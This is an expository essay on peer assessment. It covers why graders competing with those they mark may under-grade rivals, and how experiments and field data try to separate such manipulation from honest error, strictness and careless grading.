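# Telling deliberate under-grading from honest error in peer assessment, and the difficulty of penalising only the first

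## Peer assessment and the reasons a grader may give a low score

In peer assessment, the people whose work is being judged also judge one another's work. Teachers use it to mark assignments in large courses, firms use it to rate employees, and research funders use it to choose among applications, usually to save money or time. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020) point out in *Catch Me if I Can* that independent experts are often too expensive or too slow when there are many items to evaluate, whereas the people who submitted them are already available.

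Graders whose own work is in the competition may benefit from giving their rivals low scores. But people also give low scores because the work is poor, because their standards are strict, or because they were in a hurry. An organiser would like to punish only the graders who mark rivals down on purpose. This is hard, mostly because the organiser sees the score and not the reason for it.

### Three settings

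When an instructor grades on a curve, giving each grade to a fixed share of the class by rank, a student can benefit from a classmate's lower score. Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath (2024), in *Removing Bias and Incentivizing Precision in Peer-grading*, add that an absolute scale does not remove this motive, since students' relative performance still matters for jobs and further study. In their anonymous survey at a technical institute in India, 49% of 549 students expected classmates to grade aggressively to lower other people's scores and improve their own rank. The survey asked about classmates because students would probably under-report their own conduct, so the figure measures suspicion rather than behaviour.

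Colleagues competing for the same promotion have a clearer conflict of interest, since only one of them can get it. They also tend to know whose work they are rating and how close that person is to promotion, so they can single out serious contenders for low scores. *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* (2019) reports that employees did this at a Chinese professional service firm.

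Applicants for research money may also rank each other's proposals. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) traces this design, now usually called distributed peer review, to a 2009 proposal by Merrifield and Saari for allocating telescope time. The US National Science Foundation tried it in 2013, with each applicant ranking seven other proposals. One of its heaviest users is ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) describes the observatory's procedure. Each team names one member, who ranks ten other proposals from best to worst without meeting the other reviewers. If the rankings do not arrive, the observatory rejects the team's own proposal. In 2025 the process covered 1,595 proposals and produced 15,931 reviews.

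Requests for time on the ALMA telescope exceed supply by more than seven to one, so even a modest shift in ranking can decide whether a project goes ahead. But each reviewer ranks only ten of some 1,600 competing proposals, so one dishonest ranking has a limited effect. The same dishonesty would have much more effect in a department of six. In *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?*, Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues (2025) regard unfairly low scores for rivals as a risk inherent in direct competition, although the problem did not appear to be widespread in the trial they studied at the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder.

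### How marking down a rival helps

Olckers and Walsh (2024), in *Manipulation and peer mechanisms*, a survey of the field, give an example with three people, *a*, *b* and *c*, who compete for one prize. Each nominates one or both of the others, the person with the most nominations wins, and a random draw settles ties. Suppose *a* nominates *b* and *c*, *b* nominates *c*, and *c*, who thinks *b* deserves the prize, nominates *b*. Then *b* and *c* have two nominations each and an even chance of winning. If *c* nominates nobody, or nominates *a* instead, *b* drops to one nomination and *c* wins for certain. (The survey's printed list has *c* nominating *a* from the start, which must be a slip, because the tie it goes on to discuss arises only if *c* nominates *b*.)

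Suppose an instructor ranks three students by the average of the two marks that each receives from the others. Both classmates give *c* a 72. Student *a* gives *b* a 74, and *c* agrees that *b*'s work is worth 74. If *c* reports 74, *b* averages 74 and finishes ahead of *c*, but if *c* reports 68, *b* averages 71 and *c* finishes ahead, although nobody's opinion of *c*'s work has changed. Under-grading is reporting a lower score than the grader believes the work deserves. A strategic grader chooses reports for their effect on the grader's own standing. The lie here is small enough that a 68 beside a 74 looks like an ordinary difference of opinion.

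A dishonest grader's best strategy depends on whether the organiser asks for scores or rankings. Stelmakh and colleagues observe that when scores are averaged, a grader who cares only about finishing high should give everybody the lowest possible score, however good or bad the grader's own work is. This is impossible with rankings, because moving one person down moves another up, so a strategic grader has to consider which of the others are close competitors. Even with scores, a grader who wants to avoid notice may lower some marks and raise others so that the overall spread looks normal.

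Besides under-grading, graders manipulate marks by favouring friends and relatives or by trading good reviews with each other. An organiser may care just as much about these other forms, but the concern here is low marks.

### What a reported score contains

Most statistical work on the subject starts from a model that Piech, Do and colleagues (2013) set out in *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*. They had 63,199 peer grades from two runs of a large online course and wanted to correct for the habits of individual graders. In words, the model is

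reported score = true score + bias + noise.

The true score is the score a careful expert would give. Bias is the grader's average deviation from true scores, whatever its cause, so a grader with a bias of −5 marks five points too low on average. Noise is the random part of the error, which differs from one piece of work to the next and averages out over many. The table shows one grader marking three papers on a scale of 0 to 100.

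| Paper | True score | Bias | Noise | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | −5 | +2 | 67 |
| B | 80 | −5 | −3 | 72 |
| C | 60 | −5 | +1 | 56 |

The three reports fall short by 3, 8 and 4 points, an average of 5, which is the bias. The noise cancels exactly in this example, but with real graders it would cancel only roughly, and over many more papers than three. Reliability is the inverse of the variance of a grader's noise. If the noise is typically about two points either way, the variance is 4 and the reliability is 0.25. If it is about five points, the variance is 25 and the reliability is 0.04. Bias and reliability are independent in this model, so a harsh grader can be very consistent.

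In a course with a marking guide, an instructor can settle a paper's true score by grading it, but in research funding or publishing there may be nobody who can. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, identified ten main criteria in thirteen sets of reviewing guidelines. They judged that only one, completeness of reporting, has a fairly reliable answer at the time of the decision. They found none for novelty, significance, fit with the venue or clarity. Where there is no true score to compare with, the model still makes sense in theory, but an organiser cannot easily tell bias from a different and defensible view of what matters.

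### Four ways to arrive at a low mark

When a grader gives a paper 60, the simplest explanation is that the paper deserves 60. Poor work should receive low marks, and any rule that makes graders nervous about giving them has a drawback.

The paper may instead be worth 70, and the grader may have made an honest mistake. Perhaps the grader missed a correct step, which is noise. Or perhaps the grader has strict standards and marks everything ten points down, which is harshness, a downward bias not motivated by gain. *Challenges, Experiments, and Computational Solutions in Peer Review*, a survey of reviewing at scientific conferences, describes both strict reviewers who rarely give high ratings and lenient ones who usually do. Wang and colleagues trace honest differences to factors such as familiarity with the topic, technical competence, taste in research and the means available for checking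 a claim.

A low score may also come from carelessness, where a grader gives scores with little effort and is neither judging honestly nor trying to hurt anyone. *Better Peer Grading through Bayesian Inference* (Zarkoob, d'Eon and colleagues, 2022) extends the model to cover this. For each paper, a grader either makes an effort, and the report follows the equation above, or does not, and the report usually lands near the class average and occasionally anywhere on the scale. A lazy grader has reason to pick the class average because it is the safest guess at what diligent graders will report. The occasional arbitrary scores allow for people who give every paper the same low or high grade. So a good paper may get a 60 from someone who never opened it but knew that most of the class scores about 60.

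Finally, the grader may have thought the paper worth 70 and written 60 because its author is a rival.

The model has no term for this last possibility. Piech and colleagues treat each grader's bias and reliability as given. Chakraborty and colleagues keep the equation but explain differently where the numbers come from. In their account, a grader decides how carefully to look at the paper, forms an impression of it, and then adds any bias the grader likes before reporting a score. Chakraborty and colleagues say this bias may come from strategic manipulation or from generous or strict habits. A strict grader and a strategic one can therefore both have a bias of −5, and the equation is the same for both.

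Deliberate under-grading can show up as noise as well as bias. Suppose a grader marks two papers exactly right but takes 15 points off a third because it belongs to a close rival. The average error is −5, and the three errors differ from that average by +5, +5 and −10. Someone fitting the model would describe the grader as slightly harsh and rather noisy, when the grader was accurate except for one deliberately low score.

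Organisers have good remedies for honest error. *Students' Perceptions of Peer Grading* (2026), a review of classroom research, recommends training, clear marking guides and several graders for each piece of work. More graders help with noise. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* (2025) reports that, in a British trial of applicants reviewing each other's grant proposals, a measure of scoring consistency that runs from 0 to 1 rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. But averaging cancels errors only when some scores are too high and others too low. Piech and colleagues assume that bias is zero on average across graders, which is reasonable if strict and lenient people are about equally common. If many graders are competitors who mark each other down by a few points, their errors all lower the score, and adding more such graders will not remove them. A clearer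 marking guide will also do little to correct someone who already knows the right score and prefers to report another.

### Penalising manipulation and forgiving error

The aim is to design a rule that penalises deliberate under-grading and forgives inaccuracy. Olckers and Walsh conclude from the empirical studies that participants make errors in every sort of peer assessment. Some students mark consistently high or low, and people asked to rank their neighbours by need often say that they do not know. A rule that punished every wrong score would therefore penalise many people who meant no harm.

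Penalising error would also change how honest people behave. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) analyses a scheme in which assessors stake something on their verdicts and can lose it if they turn out to be wrong, with a larger possible loss for criticism. Because a risk-averse assessor values an uncertain return at less than its average, the scheme can deter people from taking part even when they would gain on average, and it discourages criticism more than endorsement. The longer the stake is locked up, the higher the expected return must be to make taking part worthwhile. The argument is theoretical and concerns a single assessor, but I think it carries over to peer assessment. Where grading is voluntary, a penalty for error gives people a reason to decline. Where it is compulsory and graders give scores, a cautious grader can still choose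 safe marks in the middle of the scale. Either way, the organiser loses some honest low scores.

One common way to forgive error is a tolerance band, a range of error that the penalty rule ignores. Suppose an instructor penalises only marks more than ten points away from the true score. In the example above, *c* won by taking six points off *b*'s work and would go unpenalised, while an honest grader who is twelve points too strict would be penalised. Wrongly flagging an honest grader or group as manipulating is a false alarm. A test's power is the probability that it flags manipulation when it is present. Widening the band reduces false alarms but also reduces power.

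If graders never made mistakes, two different scores for the same work would prove that somebody was lying. Because graders can make honest mistakes, the organiser cannot draw that conclusion. The organiser may not need to catch every dishonest grader, though. Olckers and Walsh cite studies of aid programmes in which letting local people choose the recipients could still be the best option despite some favouritism, because an outside committee may cost more and choose less well.

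The available responses to manipulation fall into three groups, which an organiser can combine. The first is audits, in which the organiser checks some of the reports and punishes manipulation. For instance, the organiser can mix in probe papers, whose true scores are known, without telling the grader which papers they are. The second is rewards, in which graders receive money or marks for truthful reports. The third is impartial mechanisms, which are rules under which a grader's reports cannot change the grader's own outcome. Most of the theoretical work has been on this third group.

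## How experiments show that competitors mark each other down

An experimenter can learn more than an organiser about why graders give low scores, by changing what the graders stand to gain. Suppose a researcher randomly divides graders of the same kind of work into two groups. The marks have no consequences for graders in the first group, but decide which grader wins a prize in the second. Because the division is random, each group should have roughly the same share of strict, careless and error-prone people. If the first group marks two points below the true scores on average and the second marks six points below, the prize probably caused the extra four points of under-grading.

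The comparison works only if the prize changes the motive for grading and nothing else. Competition may also make people rush and produce worse work, or grade in a hurry. The two main safeguards are to have an outsider with no stake score the same work and to check whether graders treat rivals differently from other people, since a strict grader should be strict with both.

### Counting envelopes and judging handwriting

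Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, had 160 students prepare letters for half an hour, in sessions of eight. For each letter, a student completed a form letter with a name and address, printed it, addressed an envelope by hand and put the letter inside. The students then went round the room. They counted the envelopes in each of the other seven boxes, picked one envelope at random from each box and rated its quality from 0 to 1. An experimenter did the same. So did a letter carrier from the US Postal Service, whom the researchers hired because the carrier had no interest in the outcome. (Olckers and Walsh list 224 participants for the version published in 2010, which reaches the same main conclusions.)

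A student's adjusted count is the number of envelopes multiplied by the quality rating, so twelve envelopes rated 0.8 make 9.6. In some sessions students earned a dollar for each adjusted envelope. In others the student with the highest adjusted count also won $25, and only the experimenter's assessment mattered. A third set of sessions offered the same $25 but averaged the assessments of the experimenter and all seven classmates, so a student who cared only about winning would report zero for everybody else. The table shows the average adjusted count per student, first by the letter carrier's assessment and then by the classmates'.

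| Payment | Letter carrier | Classmates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate, no prize | 11.1 | 11.7 | +0.6 |
| Prize, classmates' marks ignored | 12.3 | 11.3 | −1.0 |
| Prize, classmates' marks counted | 9.6 | 7.6 | −2.0 |

Without a prize, students were if anything slightly generous to their classmates, and the difference could easily be chance. When their marks helped decide a prize, students marked each other's output down by about a fifth. Neither general harshness nor random error explains this, because there is no reason to expect these students to be stricter people than those with no prize.

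Students in the middle row marked each other down by about one envelope although it could not help them, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that competing provoked an emotional and possibly unconscious response. They attribute 47% of the gap in the last row to this response and the rest to calculation, assuming that the two add up. A comparison with the generous piece-rate students would put the emotional share nearer 60%. So a large part of the marking down probably had little to do with calculated gain. Some students may even have believed their low ratings, in which case they were biased against their rivals but not deliberately under-grading.

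The researchers had students report both a count and a rating because a count is easy to check, while the quality of somebody's handwriting is partly a matter of opinion. They expected students to feel more comfortable lowering the rating, and the students did. When a classmate had produced exactly as many envelopes as the rater, quality ratings were 0.15 lower in the sessions with a prize than in those without, and 0.23 lower when classmates' marks counted towards the prize, but counts did not change detectably. Students undercounted systematically only when their marks counted towards the prize and the classmate had produced more than they had. The researchers estimated that somebody four envelopes ahead of the rater would get credit for a lead of about three.

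### Packing tomatoes for larger and smaller prizes

Students filling envelopes for half an hour may not behave like people at work. Dugar and Kamei (2025), in *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics*, ran a similar experiment with 630 experienced vegetable packers in West Bengal, India. Workers in groups of three had three minutes to fill a basket with as many tomatoes as they could while packing them well. In four of the seven versions, each worker then counted and rated the baskets of the other two, whom they knew only by code. The winner was the worker with the highest average count multiplied by average rating. An expert with 14 years in the trade also secretly scored every basket.

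In the main versions of the experiment, each group shared 1,400 rupees. The winner got 600 rupees and the others 400 each, or 800 and 300, or 1,000 and 200. Each worker packed under two of these schemes, with different partners each time, and half the workers did them in the opposite order. Dugar and Kamei could therefore compare the same people under a weaker and a stronger temptation to mark each other down, without assuming that two separate groups were alike. The table gives the average quality ratings, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

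| Prize gaps compared (rupees) | Expert, smaller gap | Expert, larger gap | Peers, smaller gap | Peers, larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 500 | 87.0 | 85.7 | 77.4 | 66.1 |
| 200 and 800 | 82.9 | 71.9 | 77.2 | 51.4 |
| 500 and 800 | 74.6 | 67.1 | 66.2 | 51.7 |

The peers rated the baskets lower than the expert did, even when the prize gap was smallest. This might be rivalry, but packers might also have stricter standards than the expert. The shortfall grew with the prize, from about 6 points to 20 in the second row, which is more useful evidence of rivalry.

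Workers packed faster and less carefully when more money was at stake, as the expert's ratings in the second and third rows confirm. In the first row, the peers' ratings fell by 11 points between the small and medium gaps, although the expert saw almost no change in quality. This is evidence against the explanation that the shortfall grows because peers are honestly harsher than the expert about badly packed tomatoes.

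Workers also marked down the quality rating far more than the count, as the students had. Among those who faced the smallest and largest gaps, peers took about 4% off the count and 29% off the quality rating when the gap was largest. Depending on the scheme, the peers' ranking of the three workers differed from the expert's in roughly 30% to 40% of groups.

Before a final round, workers could choose which of their two schemes to work under. In the comparison of the smallest and largest gaps, all 90 workers scored by the expert chose the largest gap, while 91% of the 90 scored by their peers chose the smallest. This contrast between expert and peer scoring is less secure than the one between prizes, because the researchers ran the expert sessions six months later and in a different village. The workers' choices do fit with their having noticed what their partners were doing. Dugar and Kamei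 point out that their workers were strangers who would not meet in the same group again, and that people with a reputation to protect may behave differently.

### Rivals and other colleagues

Another way to separate intent from strictness is to have the same grader mark both rivals and non-rivals. Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) did this with 144 participants in a game that imitated scientific publishing. One of the three describes the experiment in *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair* (The Conversation). Participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted each one to an exhibition of their choice. In every round they reviewed three pictures by others on a scale from 0 to 10, without knowing who had drawn them. Pictures with high scores went on display and earned money.

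In one experimental game, participants submitted pictures to exhibitions and reviewed each other's work. Reviewers competed directly with artists who had chosen the same exhibition. In one version, the displayed pictures in an exhibition shared its reward, so a rival's success cost the reviewer money. In the other, each displayed picture earned a fixed sum. Reviewers gave direct competitors lower scores than other people under the shared reward, but Olckers and Walsh report that they scored the two groups about equally under the fixed reward.

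Both comparisons are necessary. If Balietti and colleagues had looked only at the shared reward, they could not have ruled out a difference of taste, because people who choose an exhibition might hold high standards for the sort of picture that belongs there. But a difference of taste should also have shown up under the fixed reward. Reviewers also agreed with each other less when they shared the reward, as one would expect if some of them marked down pictures for reasons unconnected with quality. An organiser without the experiment would have taken this disagreement for noise.

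Leibbrandt and colleagues (2018) used a gender quota to change who competed with whom. In the version that Olckers and Walsh describe, groups of two men and two women completed tasks, reported how many tasks the others had completed, and competed for two places with higher pay. In some groups, a quota reserved at least one of these places for a woman. The quota made participants more likely to under-report women's work, and the increase came from women's reports about other women. Men under-reported men and women equally.

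The incentives explain this well. Without a quota, a woman must finish in the top two of four to be sure of the higher pay, but with one she only needs to beat the other woman. A quota does not make a woman's completed tasks harder to count, so honest error is a poor explanation for the change.

### Evidence from a real promotion system

Experimenters can assign incentives at random, but a firm's promotion records show what people do when their careers are at stake. *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* analyses ratings of 153 employees in seven departments over five years, or 432 cases counting each employee once per year. Everyone rated everyone else in their department from 0 to 10. To qualify for promotion, an employee had to be rated in the top half of colleagues at the same level and meet objective requirements for attendance, academic qualifications,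 project experience and length of service.

Huang, Shum, Wu and Xiao analysed the records. They reasoned that meeting the objective requirements should affect an employee's ratings in the same way whoever gives them. They compared raters of the same rank, who compete for the same promotions, with raters of other ranks, who do not. Their model allows for lasting differences between employees, as well as for year, rank and department. The table shows the estimated ratings, where zero is the rating that a rater of a different rank gives an employee who has not yet met the requirements.

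| Rater | Employee has not met requirements | Employee has met requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Different rank | 0 | +0.17 |
| Same rank | +0.44 | +0.11 |

Once an employee met the requirements, colleagues of other ranks raised the employee's rating slightly, whereas colleagues of the same rank lowered it by about a third of a point. Huang and colleagues call this pattern "discriminatory generosity". The name fits because same-rank colleagues rated qualified employees only 0.06 points lower than everybody else did. Most of the difference comes from their generous ratings of employees who were not yet a threat.

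Giving unqualified colleagues high marks can still hurt a qualified one, because only the top half of each level can go forward and the raised scores may push the qualified colleague below the line. Huang and colleagues add that the high marks may help to disguise the low ones. But nobody assigned these employees to their positions at random, and the pattern could have an innocent explanation. People may mark newer colleagues at their own level generously and stop doing so as those colleagues gain experience, which would produce the same table even if nobody was thinking about promotion.

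The department heads' ratings agreed better with those from other ranks (a correlation of 0.83) than with those from the same rank (0.52). Huang and colleagues take this as a further sign of manipulation because they assume the heads had no reason to distort their ratings. This evidence is weak because same-rank raters seem to have carried little weight in the totals, and an average of fewer ratings is noisier even when everybody is honest. The practical damage also seems to have been limited. When the researchers simulated promotions without the same-rank ratings, the estimated chance of promotion did not change in 47% of cases.

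Olckers and Walsh describe an experiment by Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), with 1,345 participants, in which entrepreneurs in India ranked five of their peers by profitability. For some of them, the rankings affected who would receive a business grant, and these rankings were substantially less accurate. The entrepreneurs also tended to rank friends and relatives higher, especially when grants depended on the result. The fall in accuracy therefore combines at least two kinds of dishonesty and does not measure how much people marked rivals down.

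### Why most people stop short of the lowest mark

In all of these studies, graders lied less than they would have if they had cared only about money. *Gender Differences in Performance Evaluations* (Görlitz and Sels, 2025) describes an experiment in which 140 students in Gothenburg, Sweden, competed in groups of five to think of unusual uses for a sheet of paper. Afterwards each student scored everyone in the group, including themselves, from 0 to 10. The student with the highest total received 500 kronor, about $50, and the others received 50 kronor. The surest way to win was to give oneself 10 and everyone else 0, but only eight of the 140 students did so.

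Half of the students knew that everyone would later see an objective creativity score for each group member. The score did not affect the prize, but it would make a dishonest evaluation easier to suspect. Görlitz and Sels measured how far each student's own score exceeded the average score they gave the others. Without the objective score, the difference was 4.6 points for men and 2.2 for women. With it, the difference for men fell to the level of women's, which hardly changed.

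Görlitz and Sels suggest that it was mainly men who cheated, and that they stopped when cheating became more obvious. This is plausible, but their measure of cheating combines self-praise with low marks for rivals. Men gave their competitors lower scores on average than women did, but the difference was not statistically significant. The clear difference was in how they rated themselves, and some of that could be sincere overconfidence that faded when they expected to see the facts. The experiment is better evidence that people care how their scores will look than that they mark rivals down.

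Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert (2024), in *Peer Evaluation Tournaments*, offer a theory of this restraint. They test it on what appears to be the same Gothenburg experiment, so the two papers do not confirm each other independently. In their model, a player's cheating is the number of points by which the player overstates their own quality, plus the average number of points by which the player understates the others'. Losing is worth 0, and winning is worth

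1 − θ × (the cheating that the others expect of the winner),

where θ measures how much the player minds looking like a cheat. Taking ten points off every rival has the same effect on the result as adding ten to one's own score, and it counts as the same amount of cheating.

Dufwenberg and colleagues construct an equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player would want to change alone) in which everybody has some chance of winning. Winning and losing must then be equally attractive, so the expected amount of cheating is 1/θ for every player. If θ is 1/6, that is six points. If five players score each other out of 100, a player whose work is worth 70 has an honest total of 350, and one whose work is worth 68 has 340. To reach a winning total of 370, the better player must add 20 points and the other must add 30. With an average of six points, the better player can do this 30% of the time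 and the weaker player 20%.

Everybody cheats sometimes, but better players win more often. In the experiment, each step up the objective ranking raised a student's chance of winning by 9.5 percentage points. Dufwenberg and colleagues argue that this relationship would not have appeared if all the students had simply maximised their chance of winning.

The theory also predicts more cheating when quality is harder to judge, because observers then give the winner the benefit of the doubt. This fits the envelope and tomato experiments, where graders lowered the quality rating but mostly did not change the count. The theory would also help explain why the Volkswagen Foundation's trial with grant applicants found little sign of unfairly low scores, if the applicants cared about their standing with colleagues. But research proposals are hard to judge, which should make under-grading easier to hide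 and less likely to be suspected, so the trial is inconclusive.

The ranking game that Stelmakh and colleagues ran with 55 students is no guide to restraint, because they encouraged the players to manipulate.

### What people expect and what they do

Chakraborty and colleagues' survey found that Indian students were suspicious of their classmates, but this is weaker evidence than any of the experiments because it involves no scores and no comparison. A student who once received a low mark may blame a rival when the grader was only strict. Even correct expectations can exaggerate the problem, because if three students in a class of a hundred mark their rivals down, all hundred may truthfully answer that they expect it to happen.

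At the end of each session, Carpenter and colleagues asked students whether they had expected the others to report their output correctly. Across all the sessions 89% had, but only 60% had in those where classmates' marks helped to decide the prize. Doubt was reasonable in those sessions, since fewer than half of the counts matched the letter carrier's. Students who had expected honest counts also undercounted their classmates' output by almost one envelope less than the others did. Carpenter and colleagues see this as reciprocity, where people treat others as they expect to be treated. But the students answered after they had graded, and some who had just marked down their classmates may have found it comforting to say they had expected the same from others.

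Distrust of classmates' marking also appears to make students work less. With the same $25 on offer, students produced an average of 14.8 envelopes when only the experimenter's assessment counted and 12.3 when their classmates' assessments did. Once the researchers accounted for what students expected, peer assessment no longer reduced output.

### Effects on groups and evidence about individuals

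All of this evidence comes from comparing averages under different incentives, which can establish that graders marked rivals down but rarely shows which graders did it. In Carpenter and colleagues' piece-rate sessions, where nobody gained from a mistake, slightly more than a fifth of the counts were wrong. In the sessions where classmates' marks helped to decide the prize, more than half were wrong. If honest miscounting was equally common in both, about two in five of the wrong counts in the competitive sessions were honest mistakes. A count of 11 for a box of 12 could therefore be either an honest mistake or deliberate under-grading.

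In nine of the roughly 280 assessments in those competitive sessions, the rater claimed that a classmate had produced nothing. Hardly anybody could do this by accident after looking into a box of envelopes. Penalising these nine would be easy, but most of the under-grading would go unpunished.

Dugar and Kamei came closer to observing individuals, since they had each worker's ratings under two prizes and the expert's ratings of the same baskets. But each worker rated only two baskets per round. Suppose a worker agrees with the expert on both baskets when the prize is small, and is 0.2 too low on both when it is large. The low ratings may come from rivalry or from two honest errors. Dugar and Kamei could average out such errors over the 90 workers in each version of the experiment, but an organiser who wants to accuse one worker has only four ratings.

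## Why one grader's scores rarely reveal intent

Before calling a low mark suspicious, an organiser needs to know how low honest graders' marks go. Honest error, which researchers have measured mostly in classrooms and at scientific conferences, is often larger than the few points a careful cheat would take off a rival's work. Some of it also lowers the marks of the best work most, as a dishonest rival would.

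### Errors in two large collections of peer marks

Students in the online course described earlier had little to gain from marking down one classmate among thousands. Even so, Piech and colleagues report that an estimated 43% of submissions in one run of the course received a grade more than 10 percentage points away from the staff's.

The organiser of such a course sees only the marks, so must estimate true scores and biases together. If one student gives a paper 60 and three others give it 70, the first may be harsh or the other three generous. The organiser can use the marks that all four gave elsewhere to help judge which is more likely. Piech and colleagues' program starts with a guess at every true score, bias and reliability, then revises each one using the others, hundreds of times.

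They tested the program on a few papers, each marked by about 160 students, and treated the average of those marks as the true score. Scoring a paper by the median of four marks gave a root-mean-square error of 7.95 points. Estimating and removing each grader's bias cut this to 5.42, but estimating reliability as well cut it only to 5.40. In artificial data that followed the model exactly, reliability estimates made a noticeable difference only when students graded more than ten papers each. The real students graded about five per assignment.

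An organiser can learn something about a grader's bias from a few marks, but this may not reveal intent, because strict and strategic graders can have the same bias. Marking down a single rival mostly shows up in the grader's reliability, and a few marks provide very little information about that.

A grader's bias also varies between assignments. Students' estimated biases on one assignment had a correlation of only 0.33 with those on the next. Part of this variation is estimation error, since four or five marks give only a rough idea of anyone's bias, but an organiser who expects a strict student to be equally strict every week will often be wrong.

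Piech and colleagues also found that graders pulled marks towards the middle, giving weak submissions too much and strong ones too little. The best students marked the worst submissions down significantly, while the weakest students were generous to the best work. So excellent work may receive low marks from many graders who mean no harm.

The second collection comes from CrowdGrader, a peer-marking tool for universities and schools. In *Dynamics of Peer Grading* (2023), de Alfaro and Shavlovsky analysed 113,169 reviews of 25,633 submissions. They split the error in each mark into a part due to the student who gave it and a part due to the submission, since some work is harder to grade. On a 0–100 scale, the student's part had a standard deviation of 14.2 points and the submission's part 6.4. They conclude that students cause about two thirds of the error. The students' share is about 83%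 when measured by variance, which adds up across independent errors.

Very large errors followed a different pattern, coming more often from hard-to-grade work than from habitually bad graders. Knowing that one mark for a submission is more than 20 points away from the instructor's removes about 8% of the uncertainty over whether another student's mark for the same submission is also that far out. Knowing that a student has made one such error removes only about 2% of the uncertainty over whether another of that student's marks is as bad. An organiser who finds a mark 25 points too low should probably examine the submission before the grader.

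But the finding depends on trusting the instructor. When de Alfaro and Shavlovsky measured errors against the students' own average, leaving out the highest and lowest marks, submissions and students mattered equally. They explain that if an instructor disagrees with all the students about a submission, every student seems to have made the same large error. Errors would also cluster this way if several competitors marked down the same strong submission. That is less likely in CrowdGrader, where by default 15% of a student's grade depends on marking accurately, but the marks alone do not rule it out.

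A student's complaint about an unfair grader is not reliable evidence of intent either, because it may show only that the mark was low. CrowdGrader lets students rate the reviews they receive. They gave one or two stars out of five to 44% of the rated reviews whose mark was more than 20% below the consensus, but to only 6% of those whose mark was more than 20% above it. De Alfaro and Shavlovsky attribute most of the difference to retaliation, since a review with a low mark is not obviously less helpful than one with a high mark.

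### Careless grading looks like rivalry

A grader who makes no effort harms the top students most. Suppose the class average is 70 and a careless student gives everybody 70 without reading anything.

| Paper | True score | Careless mark | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 70 | −15 |
| B | 78 | 70 | −8 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| D | 62 | 70 | +8 |
| E | 55 | 70 | +15 |

The errors average zero, so this grader appears to have no bias. But if the grader's own work is worth 80, the two most serious competitors have lost 15 and 8 points, and the weakest students have gained as much. A cheat who wanted to hurt strong rivals and keep a normal average might give similar marks. Five identical marks would at least suggest a lazy grader, but marks of 71, 69, 70, 72 and 68 would not.

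Zarkoob and colleagues, whose model allows for such graders, tested how well it could estimate how often each student makes an effort. In their simulated classes, each student marked four papers a week and behaved exactly as the model assumes. After one week, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings of students was 0.3 for effort and 0.6 for reliability. After eight weeks, it was 0.9 for reliability but at best about 0.7 for effort. They say this is unsurprising, because lazy graders in their model choose the marks that are hardest to distinguish from those of diligent graders. The correlations would probably be lower for real students, who will not fit the model so well. Allowing for effort significantly improved the model's predictions in only one of the four real courses studied.

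Information other than marks can help to identify carelessness. In *Rater behaviors in peer evaluation*, Liang, Horikoshi and colleagues (2025) studied a class of 35 at a Japanese university, where students scored group presentations in a system that recorded every click. The records showed how long each student took, how often they changed a score, and whether they scored a presentation before it began or long after it ended. Somebody who scores a talk before hearing it has not judged it honestly. But a strategic grader may also decide on a score in advance, so a hurried low mark could come from either laziness or hostility.

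Speed is not a reliable sign of carelessness. In the online course, students who rushed were unreliable and tended to be slightly generous. De Alfaro and Shavlovsky expected similar hasty guesses in CrowdGrader but did not find them, perhaps because students often had to run a program before they could mark it.

Careless mistakes can produce very large scoring errors. Bradley, in *Addressing Bias to Improve Reliability in Peer Review of Programming Coursework*, points out that programming students have to download each other's files before marking them, and sometimes enter a mark against the wrong person's work. A student who gives 30 to a program that deserves 75 may have marked a different program accurately, so even an error far outside normal noise doesn't prove malice.

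### Strict people and strict fields

Even careful experts differ widely in strictness. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, analysed 239,521 ratings from H1 Connect, a website where invited specialists recommend published biomedical papers as good, very good or exceptional. The specialists sign their recommendations and the site does not award a prize, so there is little reason to suspect rivalry. Differences in overall strictness among the 12,649 judges accounted for 26% of the variation in ratings, while differences between the papers accounted for 18%.

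Judges also valued different things. When Ward and colleagues let each judge give different weight to qualities such as novelty, differences between judges accounted for 61% of the variation, mostly because of those weights, while papers and journals together accounted for 7%. A judge who is generous on average but cares little for studies that confirm earlier results may still give one a low rating. If the study's author is a competitor, that rating will look personal.

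The exact percentages are uncertain because papers had only 1.2 ratings each on average, which makes it hard to separate a paper's quality from its rater's taste. The judges also chose the tags that described each paper, and a judge who likes a paper may choose more flattering tags. When Ward and colleagues left out judges and papers with a single rating, the estimated differences in strictness shrank, but the differences in weighting barely changed.

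Honest reviewers are also stricter in some fields than in others. Müller, Okasa and colleagues (2025) used trained language models to classify 1.3 million sentences from 39,280 reviews for the Swiss National Science Foundation in *Gender and Discipline Shape Length, Content and Tone of Grant Peer Review*. Reviewers in the social sciences and humanities wrote more critically than those in the life sciences, while reviewers in mathematics, the natural sciences and technology wrote more positively. Only 88 of the reviews came from people at Swiss institutions, so few of the reviewers can have been competing for the same funding. The study measured tone, though, and a critical review can still come with a high score.

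Scores vary between research topics too. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 50,289 papers submitted between 2021 and 2026 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference that publishes its reviewers' scores. Among papers with an average score of about 5, the conference accepted 52.6% in the five most successful topics and 6.6% in the five least successful. These are the extremes, and in 2026 the typical gap between two topics at that score was about 6 percentage points. Papers in the 20 topics with the lowest acceptance rates also had lower scores, averaging 4.49 against 5.11 in the 20 topics with the highest rates. Xu and colleagues cannot tell whether those topics have stricter reviewers or weaker papers, and an organiser who compared reviewers across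 topics would have the same problem.

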